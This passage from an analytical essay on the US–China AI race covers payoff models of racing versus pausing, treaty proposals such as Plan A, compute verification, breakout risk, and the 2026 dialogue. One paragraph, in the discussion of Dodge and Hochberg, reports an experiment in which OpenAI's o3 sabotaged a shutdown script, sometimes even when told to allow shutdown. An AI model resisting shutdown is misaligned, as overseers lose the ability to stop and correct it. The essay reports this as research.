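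The paper's appendix gives the thresholds. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Let q be the *rival's* chance of winning in that case, which is 1 − P from the leader's point of view and P from the laggard's. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing improves a country's odds. Then:

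- Against a rival that pauses, a country pauses if C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.
- Against a rival that races, it pauses if C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

If W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the winner takes everything and even a small lead matters. When the countries are level, q is one half for both, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both countries race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so a government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as victory is good would pause on its own.

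Pausing becomes easier if defeat is less than total (W = 0.7), which lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. It also becomes easier if W stays at 1 but the outcome is harder to predict (σ doubles to 0.2), which lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1 again, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. If C is 2, the leader will pause even if the laggard races, because pausing is its better choice once C reaches about 1.4. The laggard will race even if the leader pauses, because it would pause only if C were at least 3.6. Racing makes up for 0.15 of the leader's advantage in this model, so the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent.

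This is close to what Aschenbrenner proposes, and the model partly supports it. A leader can rationally slow down for safety without waiting for its rival, and the risk of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. But the laggard keeps racing, and the leader accepts a 38 percent chance of losing. With a longer lead, at Δ = 0.5, a racing laggard would win only about 3 percent of the time. However, Δ is not measured in months, so we cannot tell from the model whether a two-year lead is closer to 0.2 or 0.5. The model also leaves out preventive war, which is a greater danger when the laggard has almost no chance of winning.

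The model also has only one round, so neither country can respond to what the other does, and only two players, so no third country can overtake them both. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

The model's definition of a pause matters more. Nobody would build superintelligence in a real moratorium, but in the model both countries keep building it slowly and safely until one of them wins. With W = 1 the other gets nothing, so the laggard has little to lose by racing. In the example above, pausing is worth 0.12 to it and racing about 0.21. If a pause instead kept things as they are, and the laggard thought that worth a quarter of a victory, it would do better to pause, at least if it expected the leader to resume careful development once the laggard broke the pause. The leader, however, would give up an 88 percent chance of winning, so it might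 be harder to persuade the leader to accept a real moratorium.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. But most of their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, and in September 2026 Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. The model depends on what governments believe about C, and opinion polls are weak evidence of those beliefs.

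### Why the models disagree

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a less hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organization. In their model, two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

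Despite the report's title, the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. It is one only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the improvement in its chance of being first multiplied by the extra value of being first. If x is 0.3 and being first is worth 10 more than being second, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 2. If c is greater than 2, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

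The RAND model and the one by Roussel and colleagues differ most on what a country should do when its rival is already racing. In the RAND model, it should always race too. The cost c falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one wins, so holding back doesn't reduce the risk and makes defeat more likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger comes only from the winner's system, so a careful country that may still win makes catastrophe less likely, which is why some countries in that model pause alone. The RAND model also has no leader or laggard, so it cannot produce Subversion.

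RAND's assumption makes sense if a reckless country's AI is dangerous even when it comes second, or if racing leads to war. The other assumption makes sense if the first superintelligence can contain any that come later. Someone who believes in a decisive advantage should probably accept this second assumption, at least for the danger of losing control of AI, and so should take seriously the possibility that the leading country could gain by pausing alone.

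Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in each round, earning returns from ordinary AI until one of them develops AGI. Restraint can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and careful development earns higher returns in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once, but the threat works only if it can detect the other's acceleration. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

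As AGI gets closer, the returns from ordinary AI matter less and the choice becomes more like a single-round game. If AGI is only a year or two away, the two governments will gain little by waiting, and whether they hold back will depend mainly on whether they fear losing control more than they value being first.

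## Agreements, verification and shared safety research

If the race is a trust dilemma, restraint depends largely on how well each country can check what the other is doing. Some alternatives to racing, however, need no agreement.

### Options that need no treaty

The United States could keep a general lead in technology without rushing toward superintelligence. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. It also wants intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power independently. Holding China back would let the United States move more slowly, but the resulting lead would still give China the motive to attack that Katzke and Futerman describe.

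Washington could also regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, now favors this order, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. He expects Chinese labs to slow down too, because their progress largely builds on American progress. That is plausible while they are behind, but they are only months behind, and some might take the lead.

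Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence by sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). A state that sought dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. The main objection is that the rivals must know when to act. An intelligence explosion might look like ordinary computing from outside, so they could act too late if they waited for proof, or start a war over a harmless project if they didn't. They would therefore need much of the information that a treaty would require, but without inspectors to supply it.

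### What an agreement could limit

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centers that both sides can inspect. Each government regulates its own companies, which continue to train and sell models up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make smarter AI safe.

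Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A longer deal also gives hidden projects more time to make progress, and better technology eventually lets people train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. Yet if nobody has learned to make superintelligence safe by then, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely, and the deal would have to last longer than its designers trust it to.

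The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less in "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", a note from the research group Forethought. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. Other countries could send delegates to a convention if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights in the meantime. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States would still have the final say.

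A country with a lead of several months can give up one month and stay ahead, which makes this the easier promise to get from Washington. But a month is far too short to solve the technical problem, and Kokotajlo thinks even three months would be absurdly little. MacAskill also considers the objection that the United States would have all the power and could soon ignore whatever the convention agreed. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as moving further development into an international project. Only the guarantees would do much to reassure Beijing.

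Plan A has the opposite gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan goes into great detail about making computing power visible to governments but has no procedure for making decisions, such as when to raise the ceiling and which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. The countries might settle such procedures at MacAskill's convention, if they held it early enough.

A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would delay superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The institute acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer, but it thinks racing would be worse.

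### How each side could check the other

Verifying an AI agreement starts with each country declaring its computing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must then confirm that these declarations are accurate and that no country has undeclared large-scale computing. The paper defines "large-scale" as thousands of AI chips running for several months, which would rightly exclude most universities and small companies.

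The next step is to find the chips. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Smaller collections of chips are easier to hide, but the chips come from very few factories. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Investigators can use production and sales records to trace each batch. Inspectors can then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could begin this work at once if governments let them in.

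Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. For that, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a procedure with three stages:

1. As a data center runs a program, it produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the code and data without revealing them.
2. The inspected country later loads the real code and data into a neutral data center that both sides built and guard. If they match the string, the country has not swapped them for something innocent.
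3. Software in the neutral center tests whether the program broke the rules, and only the answer leaves the building.

The strings could come from security features that some AI chips already have. New features would take years to reach enough chips, and a suspicious government could not rule out hidden functions, because nobody can examine an entire advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip avoid many of these problems. A tap on the cables between chips can record the traffic, and power meters can show whether the declared programs account for all the work the chips did. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused effort.

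People can also provide evidence. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, and intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission. But Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who reported the state to foreigners would be taking a great risk.

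The technology for verifying an AI agreement is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around chip-based and external monitoring devices until much more research is done. Plan A gives a more optimistic estimate of one or two years to develop the monitoring technology. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center, so money is evidently not the obstacle. But if superintelligence is possible in 2028, a treaty signed soon would have to rely at first on counting chips, interviewing staff and spying.

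Some violations would still go undetected. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The time estimate depends on how many algorithmic advances leak to the secret project. Inspectors could also confirm full compliance with a rule that does not prevent the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that proof that a model used less than a certain amount of computing does not show that the model is safe.

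### When inspection reveals too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), explain why rivals so often keep arming when both would save money by agreeing not to. An agreement needs enough inspection to assure each side that the other is complying, but inspection may also show an enemy where the weapons are and how to defeat them. If detecting cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

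Agreements on AI in general look hard to verify, because armies, spy agencies and companies use the same kinds of chips and models, and an inspector who could see everything would learn military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects are different because they would need an exceptional concentration of computing power. Inspectors could watch those few sites and leave most other uses of AI alone. This argument is good as long as the sites do little else, but it weakens once armed forces run their own models in the same buildings. That is one reason Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment.

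The neutral data center is a technical answer to the same problem, since inspectors get a verdict without seeing the data. Plan A would go further and make companies publish nearly everything about how they train models. That would leave inspectors few research secrets to steal, but it would also give away those of the United States.

### Would China cheat?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose AI arms control agreements with China altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, software and talent.

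The two sides agree more than one might expect about who would gain from an agreement. One reason Alexander gives for why China might sign is its position, since an enforced tie is better than losing. Supporters respond to concerns about cheating by saying that they designed their schemes assuming both sides would try it. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles. The same treaty also supports doubts about cheating, because the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

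Dodge and Hochberg also say that inspectors would have nothing to count under an AI agreement, because the same model can draft a contract and then a cyberattack with no change in the inventory. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, and Harack and colleagues agree that detailed rules for AI weapons would be very hard to verify. But it has little force against rules about chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also require the US government to know where chips are. They report that Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Evasion would be a problem for a treaty too, but a treaty would at least let inspectors look for the chips inside China.

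Their essay describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this experiment and the argument about inspection. They take the result as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, but do not explain why it is not also a reason for the United States to slow down. They also never compare the danger of Chinese cheating with the danger of losing control of AI.

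They have a better argument from history. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, a problem that better inspection would not solve.

### Breakout

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would fail because a small head start would be worth too much. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would make a head start worth even more. The deal slows software progress but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would therefore take two weeks after a breakout in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day after one in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

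Plan A proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's data centers. The United States would put nearly all of its own in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission. A country that cheated would lose the hardware it needed, and the race would return to roughly where it was before the deal.

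Forethought sees three difficulties. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The cheat might defend its data centers or copy its models elsewhere before the attack. And the victim might decide not to attack, because the fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear first strike would also discourage it from punishing a cheat. China, for example, would lose its own data centers if it destroyed America's. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robot industry, which by then would be most of the economy. Few leaders would order that while there was any doubt about the violation.

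Forethought prefers the alternative, at least at first: stop building chips and data centers, and let software improve slowly. This would make a breakout slower, and it is easier to reverse because governments can add hardware later but will be reluctant to destroy it. The drawbacks are that better software can leak to secret projects and may produce models that are harder to monitor because they do not reason in readable text. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but its case for starting with less hardware seems persuasive, because a treaty meant to remove the temptation to cheat should not increase the reward for cheating every year.

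China would also come out stronger if Plan A collapsed. By 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, up from a tenth before the deal, and it would know all the published algorithms. If both sides carried out the threat, their reserves would leave China with about a tenth of US computing power again, but it would still know the algorithms.

### Algorithms that need less hardware

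Every scheme based on chips assumes that dangerous AI needs many of them. One critic in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic would restrict what AI researchers may publish, as the United States has done for research on military radar and nuclear weapons.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that sudden leaps that work with far less computing than the leading models use have been rare. Another participant estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. This is only moderately reassuring, because millions of expert-level AIs may soon be looking for such an algorithm. Even if only the American and Chinese governments knew of it, each could run it without the other's knowledge, and neither could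 verify that the other had refrained. Alexander concedes that deals that don't rely on trust become impossible once dangerous AI can run on academic hardware, so chip controls can gain time but cannot be permanent.

Another participant would instead use that time to destroy the chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart as soon as a treaty ended. But a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would be negligible in Plan A, could be powerful if everyone else had given up their chips.

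### Safety research that rivals can share

The US and China can cooperate on AI safety without a treaty. Ben Bucknall and colleagues, in "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" (2025), judge each area of research by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Research on verification is a good candidate by these criteria. A better power meter or a tamper-proof box for servers does not make anyone's AI more capable, and both sides have more reason to trust a device they designed together.

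Tests for dangerous capabilities are riskier to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains knowledge about building one, and a rival may learn from the results where a country's models are strongest. The two countries can still share general testing methods while keeping the questions secret. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend that governments keep parts of their own tests secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

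Methods for making AI do what its developers want are harder to classify, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to an army. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to share knowledge of AI risks feasible today, as long as the sender can tolerate possible misuse of that knowledge. Warnings about how a system failed would often meet that condition.

### What the governments have agreed

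In September 2026, during President Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the American name does not mean the talks are about machines far beyond human ability. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

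The two sides planned their next exchange for November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that they also meant to share best practices for testing advanced models, which is among the safer kinds of cooperation. As of November 17, the talks had not yet taken place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the two sides met before the end of the month or, if they did, what they achieved.

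Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision and provides no way to check that either country is keeping to it.

The September announcements set no limits on training or computing power and provide for no inspections. A warning could still keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But the channel works only if the country that had the accident reports it, and a government that feared losing a race might keep quiet.
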